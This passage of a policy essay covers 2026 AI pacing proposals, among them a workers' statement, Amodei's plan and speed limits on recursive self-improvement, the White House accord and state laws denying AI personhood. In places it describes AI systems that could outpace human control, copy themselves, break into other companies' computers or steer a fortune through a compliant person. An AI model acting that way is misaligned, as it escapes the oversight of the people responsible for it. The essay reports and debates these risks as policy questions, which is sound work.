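In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a more modest statement, "Pacing the Frontier". As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They said they feared that AI systems could soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them.

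The signatories had different reasons, some of which Mowshowitz collects in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. One OpenAI employee hopes people will share the galaxy with many superintelligences. Another thinks humanity must slow down to survive. A third, Jason Wolfe, wants democratic processes rather than individual companies to decide how fast AI should advance.

Daniel Faggella supported the statement too, although he would welcome a worthy successor. He sees the statement as a middle course between international tyranny and releasing uncontrollable AI "in all directions". This makes sense if he wants time to find out which successors are worthy. He and an opponent of succession can both want governments to be able to slow AI, and can both vote against ownerless agents, while hoping for opposite outcomes.

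The wording helped make this broad agreement possible. Nate Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean either AI models that break into other companies' computers or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz accepts that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, but thinks the ambiguity was worth it to attract more signatures. The disagreement will return if governments build the tools and have to decide whether to use them.

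The signatures also don't show what most people in the industry think. About 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening, according to one rough count that used LinkedIn for staff numbers. Some of the others may have agreed but preferred not to sign.

### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should start slowing the growth of AI's abilities now. He proposed three steps:

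1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

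Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He also appeals to choice, saying that "society must have a say" in how people use AI. But he argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined possible legislation that would require companies to assess risks, allow testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also pace the most advanced AI and set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors.

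Of the measures in his plan, the speed limits are the most closely related to the decision about ownerless agents. AIs that design the next AIs are reproducing as far as selection is concerned, even if they never copy their own files. A speed limit would give people time to inspect each generation and decide which designs to continue, as animal breeders do.

Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. But this would leave the decision to the company, and a defender of human choice would want the public to be able to stop AI development even if Anthropic disagreed.

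In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is leading, and that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also denies that any future for AI is inevitable, because regulations change which uses of a technology make money. This applies Bostrom's point about competition on a smaller scale, where governments can act without a world authority.

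A September appeal on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged companies to negotiate a common pace that third parties could verify, but insisted that this was no substitute for government action. Outside verification would address part of Karpf's worry by showing whether companies kept their promises, though it would not give the public any say in what the companies promised.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, has the same limitation. According to AP, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Such measures can make companies more careful, which matters for human survival, but a voluntary agreement gives the public no power to refuse what those companies decide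 to build.

Opponents of an AI slowdown are not necessarily successionists. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China. Both objections concern which country will lead, not whether AIs should replace people. Others oppose regulation because they distrust officials or want medical discoveries sooner.

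### Laws against AI personhood

The US states of Idaho and Utah passed laws in 2022 and 2024, respectively, denying AI legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Both laws also deny it to animals and parts of the natural environment, so legislators were probably not thinking only of AI.

Laws that bar ownerless AI agents from holding property in their own name would suit people who worry about AIs outbidding humans for land. But they wouldn't stop an agent from copying itself or make it easier to shut down. An AI could also control a fortune through a person who signs whatever it suggests.

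The law can deny AIs personhood and still give weight to their interests. Legal personhood doesn't depend on the ability to suffer, since companies are legal persons although hardly anyone thinks they can suffer, and animals generally can't own property even though they can. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further than denying personhood and declare AI systems "nonsentient", meaning unable to feel anything. Legislators can't settle whether AIs can feel by voting on it, and they don't need to, because they could deny AIs property and still ban cruelty to them.
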